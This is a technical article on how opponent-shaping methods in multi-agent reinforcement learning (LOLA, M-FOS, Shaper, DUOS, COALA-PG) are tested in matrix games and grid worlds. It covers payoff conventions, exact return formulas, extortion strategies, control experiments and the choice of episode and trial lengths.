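# Test environments for opponent shaping and their limitations

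## What opponent shaping is and what a test of it must establish

In opponent shaping, one learning agent tries to steer how another agent learns. The idea comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which several agents act in the same environment and each learns by trial and error to earn more reward. Most such agents treat the others as fixed parts of the environment. A shaper instead acts to change what its co-player (any other agent in the game, rival or partner) learns, and so how the co-player later behaves. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first such method, LOLA, and a small research field has grown from it.

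Almost all of the field's evidence comes from small games: two-choice games that the same two agents play repeatedly, a grid on which they collect coins, and a few larger grid worlds. Researchers usually report a score, but an agent can score highly in several ways that involve no shaping. Understanding why requires some knowledge of the game that underlies nearly all of these tests.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the naive learner

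The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* opens with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which two prisoners each choose to cooperate with the other or defect. If both cooperate, each serves one year. If both defect, each serves two. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other serves three. Foerster and colleagues write the years as negative rewards, and several later papers use the same numbers. Each cell gives the row player's reward, then the column player's.

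| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Defecting earns exactly 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. In a single play, mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone, although both players would prefer the −1 they get from mutual cooperation to the −2 they get from mutual defection. Repeating the game doesn't change this if the players know which round is last, because defecting is safe in that round, which makes it safe in the round before, and so on back to the start. Open-ended repetition has infinitely many equilibria, including one where both players always defect and one where both play tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Two tit-for-tat players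 average −1 per round, while two constant defectors average −2.

Payoffs differ between papers, so they should be checked before published scores are compared. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives each player 3 for mutual cooperation, and gives 5 to the defector and 0 to the cooperator when only one defects. Compared with mutual cooperation, a player who defects on a cooperator gains 1 in the table above and 2 in this version, while a cooperator who meets a defector loses 2 and 3 respectively, so no rescaling turns one version into the other. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) uses the same four numbers as Foerster and colleagues but swaps the rewards in the two mixed cells, apparently because it lists the column player's reward first. A programmer who copied that table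 and took the first number as the row player's reward would reward cooperating with a defector.

A naive learner is an agent that improves its own reward and treats everyone else as a fixed part of the environment. After each episode it moves its policy parameters φ to φ + α∇R(φ, φ′), where α is its learning rate, R its own reward and φ′ the co-player's current parameters. Two naive learners usually end in mutual defection. In the table above, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Suppose the co-player responds only to the player's last move, cooperating with probability p after cooperation and q after defection. Cooperating now then lowers the player's payoff by 1 this round and raises its expected payoff by 2 × (p − q) in the next. With the usual discount factor of 0.96 per round, cooperating increases total reward only if p − q exceeds about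 0.52. Tit-for-tat meets this condition, with p = 1 and q = 0, but a randomly drawn policy seldom does, since its p and q are equal on average. Both learners therefore drift towards defection, each one's drift lowers p for the other, and soon neither has anything to gain by cooperating. Neither learner's update accounts for how its own defection teaches the other to defect.

Foerster and colleagues trained 50 such pairs, which averaged −1.98 per round. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, and most of them had learned something close to tit-for-tat.

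### Episodes and trials

A typical shaping experiment nests one learning process inside another. Khan and colleagues set out the procedure roughly as follows.

1. The experimenter draws a fresh co-player, usually with a random policy, and clears the shaper's memory.
2. The two agents play one episode, which is one run of the underlying game from start to reset.
3. The co-player updates its policy, and the shaper's reward from the episode goes into a running total.
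4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a set number of episodes. The whole series is a trial.
5. A training algorithm adjusts the shaper's parameters so as to raise the total, and a new trial begins with a new co-player.

The vocabulary varies. Lee and colleagues write "match" for episode and "lifetime" for trial, and other papers write "meta-episode" for trial.

Summing rewards over the trial makes shaping worthwhile, because a sacrifice in early episodes can change what the co-player learns and so raise the shaper's reward in later ones. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) pairs a shaper, M-FOS, with a naive learner for 100 episodes of the prisoner's dilemma. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner had become fairly cooperative, then alternated between defection and a policy close to extortion, which makes cooperation the co-player's best reply while the extorter keeps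 most of the gain. M-FOS averaged −0.51 and the naive learner −2.14, worse than the learner would have done by defecting throughout. The learner took only one gradient step per episode, so it kept adapting to a policy that M-FOS had already stopped using.

Khan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of memory that an agent needs to shape a co-player. History is what the agent remembers from the current episode, and tit-for-tat requires at least one move of it. Context is what the agent remembers from earlier episodes of the same trial. The agent can use context to tell how the co-player is changing, for instance how fast it learns or whether it has stopped learning.

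Freezing a shaper can mean fixing its trained parameters or fixing its policy. Experimenters normally fix the parameters before evaluation, but the shaper's behaviour can still change during a trial, because its memory changes or it chooses a new policy for each episode. Fixing the policy is a much stronger intervention, because the agent then responds to each situation in the same way throughout the trial.

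### Two families of shapers

LOLA belongs to the family of methods that differentiate through the co-player's update. An ordinary learner improves V¹(θ¹, θ²), its expected return given its own parameters θ¹ and the co-player's θ². A LOLA agent improves V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), where Δθ² is the step a naive learner would take next. Since that step depends on θ¹, the derivative has an extra term. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a general form of this idea, in which the shaper's gradient is the sum of a direct term and a shaping term. The direct term is the effect of the shaper's parameters on its own reward with the co-player held fixed. The shaping term is their effect on the co-player's internal state, multiplied by the effect of that change on the shaper's reward. In LOLA, the internal state is the co-player's parameters. This split is useful for testing because a score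 reflects both terms, and the experimenter wants to know about the shaping term.

LOLA needs the co-player's parameters, or an estimate of them, and it assumes a rule for how the co-player learns. It looks only one learning step ahead, and it models the co-player as a naive learner even when the co-player is another LOLA agent.

Model-free shapers drop the derivative. They play many trials and keep the changes that raise the total reward. In M-FOS, a higher-level policy picks a new playing policy for the agent in each episode. *The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) trains a single policy that changes only between trials. Shaper (Khan and colleagues, 2024) is a single recurrent network that keeps its memory from episode to episode and clears it only when the trial ends, so it has both history and context. In principle, these methods don't need access to the co-player's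 parameters, though M-FOS does take the co-player's policy as input in the matrix games. They do need a great deal of play. Balaguer and colleagues used 10,000 outer updates, each after 50 learning steps by the co-player, for games whose policies consist of five probabilities.

Either family can serve cooperation or exploitation. M-FOS exploited naive learners, yet averaged −1.01 against another M-FOS agent after a training schedule that moved gradually from naive learners to M-FOS agents. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's article, M-FOS steered every co-player in the test into constant mutual cooperation when it was rewarded for the average of both players' returns. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, explain the connection. Extortion is the best strategy against a naive learner, but two agents that try to extort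 each other push each other towards cooperating. They showed this with sequence models that adapt within a single episode, through memory alone. Co-player learning therefore need not involve parameter updates, and experimenters have to specify which kind of learning they mean. Published results should also give both players' rewards, since −0.51 looks excellent on its own but doesn't show that the other player received −2.14.

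### Four explanations for a good score

An agent that scores well against a learning co-player may have shaped that co-player. There are at least three other explanations for the score, and each requires its own measurement.

| What happened | What to measure | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| The agent changed what the co-player learned | The co-player's behaviour in each episode of the trial, next to the same co-player facing an ordinary learner; a replay with the shaper's policy frozen | The co-player ends up with a policy it would not otherwise have reached |
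| The agent merely played well against a fixed or weak policy | Scripted co-players, which do not learn, and the same co-player with its updates off | The score hardly changes |
| The agent stopped the co-player from learning at all | A competence check | The co-player never acquires the basic skills of the game |
| Both agents cooperate without responding to each other | A scripted defector in the partner's place | The agent goes on cooperating |

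In the prisoner's dilemma, good play against a weak policy is easy to mistake for shaping. A constant defector facing a constant cooperator earns 0 per round, the highest reward in the table, though neither player has learned anything. If the co-player instead learns slowly, starting at 50% cooperation and barely changing during a short trial, the defector earns about −1 per round, the same as two players who always cooperate. Plotting the co-player's cooperation rate by episode distinguishes these cases from shaping, which the average reward over the trial cannot do. Against a constant defector, the rate stays flat or falls, whereas in the M-FOS runs it rose at first.

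Khan and colleagues used a sharper version of the same check. Their co-player stopped updating after two episodes, without warning. Shaping was then no longer useful, and the right response was to exploit the co-player's fixed policy. Shaper did so, defecting against both defectors and cooperators, and averaged −0.8 per round, while a version without context averaged −1.25. The check tests whether an agent can tell a learner from a non-learner, which is somewhat more than shaping strictly requires, so failing it does not rule shaping out.

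Blocked learning matters most in games that demand some skill. In the Coin Game, a grid world in which agents collect coins, Khan and colleagues found that a practised agent could take the coins before a beginner reached them. The beginner received almost no reward signal and learned very little, so the practised agent's score looked like evidence of successful shaping. They addressed this by confirming that a beginner can still learn to collect coins against a competent opponent. The problem is milder in matrix games, where every move earns a payoff, but a co-player still cannot learn what follows mutual cooperation if mutual cooperation never occurs.

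The score that two copies of an agent reach together does not distinguish unconditional cooperation from reciprocity. Two agents that always cooperate earn −1 each per round, and so do two tit-for-tat players. Against a constant defector, the unconditional cooperator earns −3 in every round, while the tit-for-tat player earns −3 once and −2 from then on. In a matrix game the experimenter can also check the policy directly, by comparing how often the agent cooperates after the other has cooperated and after it has defected. Scripted co-players such as this defector work best if the agent has not trained on them, but some agents have. Lee and colleagues, for example, gave near-constant cooperators and near-constant defectors a tenth each of their agent's early training.

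### Replaying a trial with the shaper frozen

Lee and colleagues made the clearest published attempt to isolate the effect on the co-player. Their agent, DUOS, applies a learned rule that rewrites its policy after every match, using only its own experience and payoffs. It played the prisoner's dilemma against a naive learner for 50 matches of 20 rounds. Both cooperated in about half of the rounds at first. By the end, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%, which earned DUOS 4.39 of a possible 5 points per round.

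The researchers then reran the trials with DUOS frozen from the first match at the policy it had previously reached by the fiftieth. The naive learner was the same and started from the same policy as before. This time it cooperated in 14.1% of rounds by the end, and DUOS earned 1.37 points per round. The result held for all five separately trained copies of the rule. The naive learner did slightly better against the frozen agent, earning 1.15 points per round over the whole trial compared with 0.90 against the adapting agent. This confirms that the adapting agent was exploiting it.

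The gap is large, and it rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that DUOS's final policy would have drawn cooperation from any learner. The cooperation depended on the sequence of policies. But the frozen policy was an extreme control, because by match 50 DUOS was mostly defecting, and a naive learner that faces a near-constant defector from the start will learn to defect. The comparison doesn't show which of the earlier policies taught the learner to cooperate, or whether any one of them would have been enough alone. Freezing DUOS at several points in the trial, such as matches 5, 15 and 30, would answer that with little extra work.

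The replay detects only adaptation by the shaper within the trial, and a shaper need not adapt. The Good Shepherd's policy never changes during a trial, so freezing it has no effect, yet it still steers learners. When Khan and colleagues set their implementation of it against a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, it averaged −1.0 and the learner −1.3, while two naive learners got −2.0 each. A replay score that stays high is therefore no evidence against shaping. For an agent of that kind, the useful control freezes the co-player at its starting policy while the shaper plays as before. Any gain the shaper makes when the co-player's updates are turned back on comes from the co-player's learning.

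## Choosing a matrix game and computing its returns

Freezing the co-player shows how much a shaper gained from the co-player's learning, but the game determines how much it could gain and how. Most experimenters begin with a matrix game, in which two players repeatedly choose between two moves and receive rewards from a small table. Four of these games recur in the literature. Lu and colleagues used the first three with the payoffs below, and *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (Qiao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used the fourth.

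| Game | Rewards to one player | What a shaper has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | −1 if both cooperate, −3 for cooperating alone, 0 for defecting alone, −2 if both defect | Lead the co-player out of mutual defection, or extort it |
| Matching pennies | +1 if the two coins match, −1 if they differ; the other player gets the reverse | Keep up with a co-player whose policy keeps changing |
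| Chicken | 0 if both swerve, −1 for swerving alone, +1 for going straight alone, −100 if both go straight | Make a threat that the co-player gives way to |
| Stag Hunt | 4 if both hunt the stag, −10 for hunting it alone, 3 for hunting the hare alone, 1 if both hunt the hare | Bring the co-player to the better but riskier outcome |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a shaper can raise both players' rewards by ending mutual defection, or raise only its own by defecting on a learner that keeps cooperating. Matching pennies is zero-sum, so a positive score always comes at the co-player's expense. It also separates agents that adapt during a trial from agents that don't. If a shaper's fixed policy favours heads in any situation, the co-player learns to exploit it. The only safe fixed policy is to play each side half the time, which earns 0. An agent with memory can observe how the co-player's policy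 is changing and anticipate its next moves.

That makes matching pennies a good test of tracking but a weaker test of shaping. An agent that predicted the learner's next policy without trying to influence it would also win. An experimenter who wants to claim that an agent shapes the learner needs such a predictor as a baseline.

Chicken and Stag Hunt pose different problems. In Chicken, an agent gains from going straight only if its co-player learns to swerve, and two agents that both try to teach the other to swerve will crash. In Stag Hunt, the players want the same outcome and only need to trust each other to pursue it.

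### The exact value of a pair of policies

A memory-one policy looks only at the last round, and five numbers describe it: the probability of cooperating in the first round, and the probabilities of cooperating after each of the four outcomes CC, CD, DC and DD, where the first letter is the player's own last move. Tit-for-tat is 1, then 1, 0, 1, 0. Constant defection is five zeros. When two such policies meet, the chance of each next outcome depends only on the current one, and the expected discounted reward has an exact formula, which Foerster and colleagues derived:

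V = (1 − γ) · p₀ᵀ (I − γP)⁻¹ r

- p₀ holds the probabilities of the four outcomes in the first round, and ᵀ turns this column of numbers into a row.
- P is a four-by-four matrix. The entry in row s and column s′ is the probability that outcome s′ follows outcome s.
- r holds the player's reward for each outcome, here −1, −3, 0 and −2.
- γ is the discount factor per round, usually 0.96.
- I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

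The inverse (I − γP)⁻¹ equals the infinite sum I + γP + γ²P² + ⋯, so p₀ᵀ(I − γP)⁻¹ gives the discounted number of rounds that the pair spends in each of the four outcomes. Multiplying this by r gives the total discounted reward, and multiplying that total by 1 − γ gives the average reward per round.

When tit-for-tat plays a constant defector, the first round is CD from tit-for-tat's side, so p₀ is (0, 1, 0, 0), and every later round is DD. The discounted counts are one round of CD and 0.96 + 0.96² + … = 24 rounds of DD. Tit-for-tat's total is −3 − 48 = −51, or −2.04 per round. The defector's total is 0 − 48 = −48, or −1.92 per round. If the defector had always cooperated, it would have averaged −1.

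The same pair makes a good test of the code, with the constant defector as the row player and tit-for-tat as the column player. The column player sees every outcome with the letters reversed. If the code doesn't reverse them, tit-for-tat treats "the other defected on me" as "I defected on the other" and cooperates forever, so the computed returns are 0 and −3 instead of −1.92 and −2.04.

*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) and *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) leave out the factor 1 − γ, so their returns are discounted totals rather than averages. This doesn't change which policy is better, but at γ = 0.96 it makes returns and their gradients 25 times larger. A naive learner with a learning rate of 1 on totals takes the same step as one with a rate of 25 on averages,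 so copying the rate without the scale produces a different co-player. Meulemans and colleagues also add 2 to every payoff, which makes mutual defection worth 0 and mutual cooperation worth 1. The game is the same, but the scores need converting before they can be compared with results that use the original payoffs.

### Extortion, and scores that no extorter could reach

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson proved a surprising fact about the repeated prisoner's dilemma. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* restates it, a player who looks only at the previous round can enforce a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs. The name for these policies, zero-determinant strategies, comes from the algebra of the proof. The extortionate ones fix the split of the gains. According to *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, the extorter's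 long-term payoff rises by χ, a number of at least 1, for each unit that the co-player's rises. With the usual payoffs, and no discounting, this means

extorter's average + 2 = χ × (co-player's average + 2).

Meulemans and colleagues show that, with these payoffs, the extorter cooperates with probability 1 − s(χ − 1) after CC, 1 − s(2χ + 1) after CD, s(χ + 2) after DC and 0 after DD, where s is any positive number up to 1/(2χ + 1). Setting χ = 1 and s = 1/3 gives tit-for-tat. Setting χ = 3 and s = 1/7 gives probabilities of 5/7, 0, 5/7 and 0. Against a co-player that always cooperates, this extorter cooperates in five rounds out of seven on average. The co-player then averages about −1.57 and the extorter about −0.71. The extorter gains 1.29 over mutual defection, three times the co-player's gain of 0.43. The co-player would get only −2 by defecting, so a learner that follows its own reward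 ends up cooperating.

Extortion can also work on people. In the laboratory games of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, extortionate computer programs did better than generous ones when play was long enough and the human subjects knew that they faced a computer. Extorters do badly against each other, however, because if both players enforce the equation with χ above 1, the only payoffs that satisfy both versions are −2 and −2. *The Art of War* studies these strategies in populations, where they are unstable in general but can be effective if a player can identify its opponent and adjust to it.

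The equation also helps in judging published scores. The two margins over −2 always have the same sign, so an extorter with a fixed policy can't score above −2 while its co-player scores below −2. More generally, under this payoff table, a shaper can average more than −0.5 only if its co-player averages less than −2, which the co-player could avoid by defecting in every round. Such scores therefore mean that the co-player was not playing close to its best reply.

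M-FOS's average of −0.51 against a naive learner's −2.14 shows this lag. Lu and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the naive learner with one that could see M-FOS's next policy and take a thousand gradient steps towards its best reply before playing. M-FOS's average fell to −0.71, and the two players' payoffs lay close to a straight line in M-FOS's favour, as they do under extortion. M-FOS had therefore gained roughly 0.20 from the learner's slowness. Anyone claiming extortion should test against such a best-responding co-player, which takes little compute in a game this small.

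The published table also somewhat overstates M-FOS's performance. Lu and colleagues trained it with two optimisers, PPO (a standard policy-gradient method) and a genetic algorithm, and their main tables give the better result for each opponent. Against a naive learner, the version trained with the genetic algorithm scored only −0.745, and the learner scored −1.69. Against LOLA, the same version scored −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09, while the PPO version scored −1.03 to LOLA's −1.02, which is close to mutual cooperation. The finding that M-FOS exploits LOLA therefore holds for only one of the two optimisers.

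### The same shapers in finite games

Khan and colleagues adapted the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies into finite games in which agents learn from sampled rounds and the naive learner trains with PPO. Each shaper played against 20 randomised co-players. The table gives the shaper's average reward per round, then the learner's.

| Agent | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies |
|---|---|---|
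| Shaper | −0.1, −2.8 | 0.9, −0.9 |
| M-FOS | −0.6, −2.3 | 0.8, −0.8 |
| The Good Shepherd | −1.0, −1.3 | 0.0, 0.0 |
| Two naive learners | −2.0, −2.0 | 0.0, 0.0 |

The Good Shepherd keeps its policy fixed during a trial, so its return of 0.0 in matching pennies is the highest it can achieve in theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, it earns 1.0 more than under mutual defection and its opponent earns 0.7 more, which would fit an extortion factor of about 1.4.

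Shaper's result is different. Its averages of −0.1 for itself and −2.8 for the learner are consistent with Shaper defecting on a cooperating learner in nine rounds out of ten and both cooperating in the tenth. Khan and colleagues describe the policies of all three shapers as extortion-like, but no fixed extorter could produce these averages, because the learner kept cooperating with a partner that almost always defected. Since a random policy starts near 50% cooperation, Shaper must have raised that rate, which is shaping by any definition. The result also depended on the learner being very slow to adapt, so a faster learner would lower Shaper's score.

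Matching pennies is an example of how much the learner matters. M-FOS earned 0.8 in this version and 0.20 in the earlier, exact version of Lu and colleagues. Both papers use the same names for the game and the method, but the learner in the earlier version followed exact gradients in an infinite game, while the learner in this version trained with PPO on sampled rounds. Neither paper isolates which change caused the difference.

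### How the payoffs drive the result

In Lu and colleagues' version of Chicken, a player loses a hundred times as many points in a crash as by swerving while the other player goes straight. After a single update against most random policies, LOLA goes straight with high probability. This threat works on agents that adapt to it, and LOLA scored 0.94 against a naive learner and 0.87 against M-FOS. Two LOLA agents scored −85.96 each, which corresponds to a crash in about 86% of rounds. Each agent assumed the other was a naive learner, an assumption that *COLA* (2022) calls "arrogant".

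M-FOS lost to LOLA partly because it had to start from a random policy in the experiment, which gave LOLA time to commit first. When M-FOS could also learn its opening policy, its return was 0.5 and LOLA's was −1.5.

With a crash payoff of −100, going straight beats swerving only if the other player swerves more than 99% of the time. If a designer changes only that payoff, to 0, going straight beats swerving whatever the other player does, and two players who always go straight earn 0 each, the same as two who always swerve. The game then has no threat left to test, and a pair that crashed as often as the two LOLA agents would look harmless. To preserve the game's structure with a crash worth 0, the designer must raise the other payoffs, for instance to 3 each if both swerve, 1 for swerving alone and 4 for going straight alone. This lowers the threshold from 99% to 50% and makes the worst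 possible average return 0. In an average over several games, constant crashing would have little effect with these milder payoffs but would dominate the result with the original ones.

Stag Hunt has the same sensitivity. With Qiao and colleagues' payoffs, hunting the stag is the better choice only if the other player does so with a probability above 11/12. Learners that start with a probability near 1/2 of hunting the stag therefore drift towards the hare. LOLA ended there, with a return of about 0.90 for each player, and so did two related gradient methods, SOS and CGD. If hunting the stag alone gave a payoff of 0 instead of −10, the threshold would be 1/2, and some of these runs might well have ended differently.

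Qiao and colleagues' own method, PBOS, reached a reward of 3.99 for each agent. A PBOS agent adds the co-player's loss to its own, with a weight that it learns. In Stag Hunt the weight grew to more than 9, so each agent in effect counted the other's reward far more than its own. This solves the coordination problem by changing the agents' objectives, and both agents have to change. Against LOLA, SOS or CGD, a PBOS agent chose the hare and got a reward of 1. To avoid relying on one choice of payoffs, Qiao and colleagues also ran the methods on 5,000 random two-by-two games, with every reward a whole number between −7 and 7. PBOS pairs averaged a joint reward of 2.84 and LOLA pairs 2.59, compared with 3.50 for the best equilibria. Random games guard against tuning a method to one payoff table, but the average doesn't show which kinds of game a method fails in.

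Zhao and colleagues vary difficulty more systematically. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player receives f/2 for every player who cooperates, including itself, and loses 1 if it cooperates. The game is a dilemma when the cooperation factor f is between 1 and 2. At f = 4/3 the payoffs are 1/3, −1/3, 2/3 and 0, and multiplying by 3 and subtracting 2 gives the standard table. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 − f/2 and raises the other's by f/2, so the threshold for p − q above which cooperating gives the higher return, 0.52 at the standard payoffs, becomes 0.85 at f = 1.1 and 0.26 at f = 1.6. A single experiment at the standard payoffs therefore tests only one level of difficulty.

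### Tables, neural networks and sampled returns

Matrix games are deliberately simplified. Cooperation is one labelled move, so an agent never has to work out which behaviour counts as cooperative. Khan and colleagues contrast this with situations in which cooperating takes a repeated commitment and no single action is clearly cooperative. The co-player's whole policy also fits into five numbers, which is why M-FOS could take it as an input. Even in the same game, results can fail to hold when the agent stores its policy differently.

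Zhao and colleagues showed this with LOLA. They trained pairs of agents in the one-step-memory prisoner's dilemma with exact returns and changed only the form of the policy, with 20 runs for each setting. The table shows how often the trained agents cooperated after a round of mutual cooperation. POLA is the paper's correction of LOLA.

| Cooperation factor f | LOLA, table of five numbers | LOLA, neural network | POLA, neural network |
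|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| 1.33 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.99 |
| 1.4 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 1.6 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

At the standard payoffs, LOLA learned tit-for-tat almost perfectly with a tabular policy, but often did not with a neural network. A harsher test kept the tabular policy and applied an invertible change of basis to its five parameters. LOLA then never learned tit-for-tat, even though the agent could still represent every policy.

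The cause is LOLA's update, a gradient step in parameter space whose direction depends on how the parameters encode behaviour. Two networks with different weights but identical behaviour can behave quite differently after one LOLA update. POLA instead penalises each agent according to how far its new action probabilities are from its old ones. In its ideal form the update is the same for any encoding, and the practical versions come close. The POLA agents didn't play pure tit-for-tat. With a network at low f, they still cooperated nearly half the time after the other player had defected on them, though almost never after mutual defection. Zhao and colleagues count a run as having found tit-for-tat if the agents cooperate with each other and cooperate less than 65% of the time after a defection, a threshold they concede is somewhat arbitrary.

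The gap persisted when agents could condition on the whole history of the game and had to learn from sampled play at f = 1.33. The LOLA agents often learned to always defect. The POLA agents nearly always cooperated with each other and defected against a scripted defector. So a matrix-game result for tabular policies doesn't necessarily hold for networks, and a failure with networks may be due more to the update rule than to the game.

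Exact returns can also hide a method's faults. M-FOS reached mutual cooperation in matrix games where Lu and colleagues computed returns exactly. Meulemans and colleagues used the M-FOS policy-gradient rule to train a recurrent sequence model on sampled games, in a population of naive learners and other agents like it, and the whole population ended up defecting. When they trained the same model with their own rule, COALA-PG, it extorted the naive learners and cooperated with the agents like it.

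Meulemans and colleagues trace the failure to a missing factor of 1/B. A learner that trains on samples usually plays B games in parallel, 16 in this experiment, and averages over them before it updates. One action by the shaper in one game therefore moves the learner's update by only about 1/B, but the learner's new policy then affects all B games in the next episode. A correct gradient also weighs the reward from the current episode by 1/B, to keep the two effects in proportion. The M-FOS rule, as they reconstructed it from its public code, omits this factor. The current reward then counts 16 times too heavily and outweighs the effect on the learner's future behaviour, which makes defecting look best. (One sentence in the paper reverses the direction of the error, but its equations and gradient measurements support the direction given here.) With exact returns there are no parallel samples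 to average, so the problem can't arise and the test can't detect it.

Meulemans and colleagues ran the M-FOS rule on their own single sequence model, without M-FOS's separate higher-level policy, because Khan and colleagues had found that the single model performed better. The result therefore concerns the update rule rather than M-FOS as Lu and colleagues built it. M-FOS agents could also learn to cooperate when they trained against COALA-PG agents, and each agent then earned about 0.85 on a scale where mutual cooperation is worth 1.

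### What exact solutions have explained

The exact games are still useful, partly because they need little compute. Most of Zhao and colleagues' one-step-memory experiments took minutes on free processors, while each Coin Game run took about a day on a graphics processor. An experimenter can therefore sweep over payoffs, learning rates and starting policies, which is seldom practical in larger environments.

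Matrix games also let researchers identify what an agent has learned. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that a strategy is zero-determinant only if its cooperation probabilities satisfy a precise algebraic relationship. A trained agent will hardly ever satisfy it exactly, but researchers can measure how close it comes. Meulemans and colleagues searched for the extortion policy nearest to each of 64 policies they had trained against naive learners. The trained policies were close to extortion policies, but 64 random policies were not. No comparable catalogue of known strategies exists for the policies of large networks in grid worlds.

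Two agents that try to extort each other push each other towards cooperation, but the exact game showed that they must first learn to extort. Learning-aware agents that train only against each other stay in mutual defection, because none of them sees a co-player learn and so none discovers that its behaviour can change a co-player's. In a mixed group, training against naive learners moves an agent from defection towards extortion, and training against other learning-aware agents, which don't yield to extortion within a trial, then moves it towards cooperation.

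Exact gradients let Meulemans and colleagues check this at particular points. In the mixed group, mutual defection is not an equilibrium. A constant defector gains by sometimes cooperating after its co-player has cooperated, because that rewards naive learners for cooperating. Mutual tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium either, because an agent can shape naive learners faster by departing from it a little. The resulting policies still cooperate fully with each other.

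The same analysis explains an odd result with LOLA. LOLA agents that look one or a few learning steps ahead cooperate with each other, but agents that look 20 steps ahead do badly because they try to extort each other. When Meulemans and colleagues froze one of these far-sighted policies and trained a new naive learner against it, the learner ended up cooperating on unfair terms. From the scores alone, the original pair would seem to be constantly defecting.

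In line with the main prediction, COALA-PG agents in the sampled game cooperated with each other when three-quarters of their opponents were naive learners, and failed to cooperate when the pool had none. Whether two shapers cooperate in a matrix game therefore depends on whom they trained with, so reporting the mix of training opponents with a published score is as important as reporting the payoffs and the learning rate.

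## Setting the length of episodes and trials

Exact returns cover infinitely many rounds, so experimenters who use them don't have to choose when an episode ends. When agents play a game move by move, both episodes and trials need an end. The experimenter therefore sets three horizons: the number of steps in an episode, the number of episodes in a trial, and the discount factor γ, which determines how much an agent weights later rewards. Published tests differ greatly in the first two, and the same shaper can look strong in one format and weak in another.

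### How far ahead the learner looks

An agent with discount factor γ weights a reward d steps away by γᵈ. In a game with no end, these weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is the effective length of the game for that agent. At the usual γ = 0.96, it is 25 steps. Steps beyond that have little effect on what the agent learns. In a 100-step episode, for example, the second half carries less than an eighth of the total weight. In a 16-step episode the weights add up to only 12, so the reset limits how far ahead the agent looks more than the discount does.

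The effective length matters more when the players meet only occasionally. With the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs, defecting on a cooperator gains 1 point immediately. If the other player then defects for good, the defector loses 1 point at every later meeting. When meetings are d steps apart, those losses are worth γᵈ + γ²ᵈ + … = γᵈ/(1 − γᵈ), which exceeds the 1 point gained only if γᵈ is above one half. At γ = 0.96, d can therefore be at most 16. A matrix game easily meets this condition because d is 1. In a grid world where the players need 20 steps to meet again, the later losses are worth only about 0.8 points, so the learner does better by defecting. Khan and colleagues kept 0.96 for the learners in their grid worlds, and anyone who reuses that setting should first count the steps between meetings.

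Shapers can have a second discount factor that applies across episodes. Lu and colleagues set it to 0.99 for M-FOS, which gives an effective length of 100 episodes, the length of their matrix-game trials. Rewards in the hundredth episode count about 37% as much as those in the first, so training somewhat favours gains that come early.

### The formats in use

| Shaper and game | Steps per episode | Episodes per trial | Steps per trial | Learner's γ |
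|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS, prisoner's dilemma | no end (exact returns) | 100 | – | 0.96 |
| M-FOS, Coin Game | 16 | 16 | 256 | 0.96 |
| Shaper, matrix games | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.96 |
| Shaper, Coin Game | 16 | 600 | 9,600 | 0.96 |
| Shaper, prisoner's dilemma in a grid world | 128 | 500 | 64,000 | 0.96 |
| DUOS, matrix games | 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.96 |
| DUOS, Coin Game | 16 | 16 | 256 | 0.96 |
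| COALA-PG, prisoner's dilemma | 10 | 20 | 200 | 0.99 |
| COALA-PG, CleanUp-lite, naive co-players | 64 | 100 | 6,400 | 0.99 |
| COALA-PG, CleanUp-lite, mixed group | 64 | 5 | 320 | 1 |

CleanUp-lite is a small grid game in which two agents harvest apples that grow only if an agent cleans a nearby river. The longest trial in the table has 320 times as many steps as the shortest. Trial length can vary widely even within one game. In the Coin Game, a naive learner gets 16 episodes to adapt to M-FOS in one paper and 600 to adapt to Shaper in another.

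The format of 600 episodes of 16 steps almost certainly belongs to the Coin Game, although the hyperparameter tables of Khan and colleagues list it under matching pennies and list 100 episodes of 100 steps under the Coin Game. The captions look misplaced because the evaluation figure for both matrix games describes trials of 100 episodes. Lee and colleagues, who rebuilt Shaper partly from its configuration files, also give the Coin Game the same training budget that appears under the matching-pennies caption.

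Lee and colleagues also point out that the sixteenth step of a Coin Game episode resets the board and gives no reward. A trial of 16 episodes with 16 steps each therefore has only 240 steps that can give a reward, so dividing the total reward by 256 understates the reward per step by about 6%.

### Short episodes leave little room to respond

Reciprocity works only if enough rounds remain for players to respond to each other. Over n rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, a constant cooperator earns −n in total and a constant defector earns −2(n − 1), so the cooperator earns n − 2 more points. The difference is 0 points in a two-round episode, 8 in a ten-round episode and 98 in a hundred-round episode.

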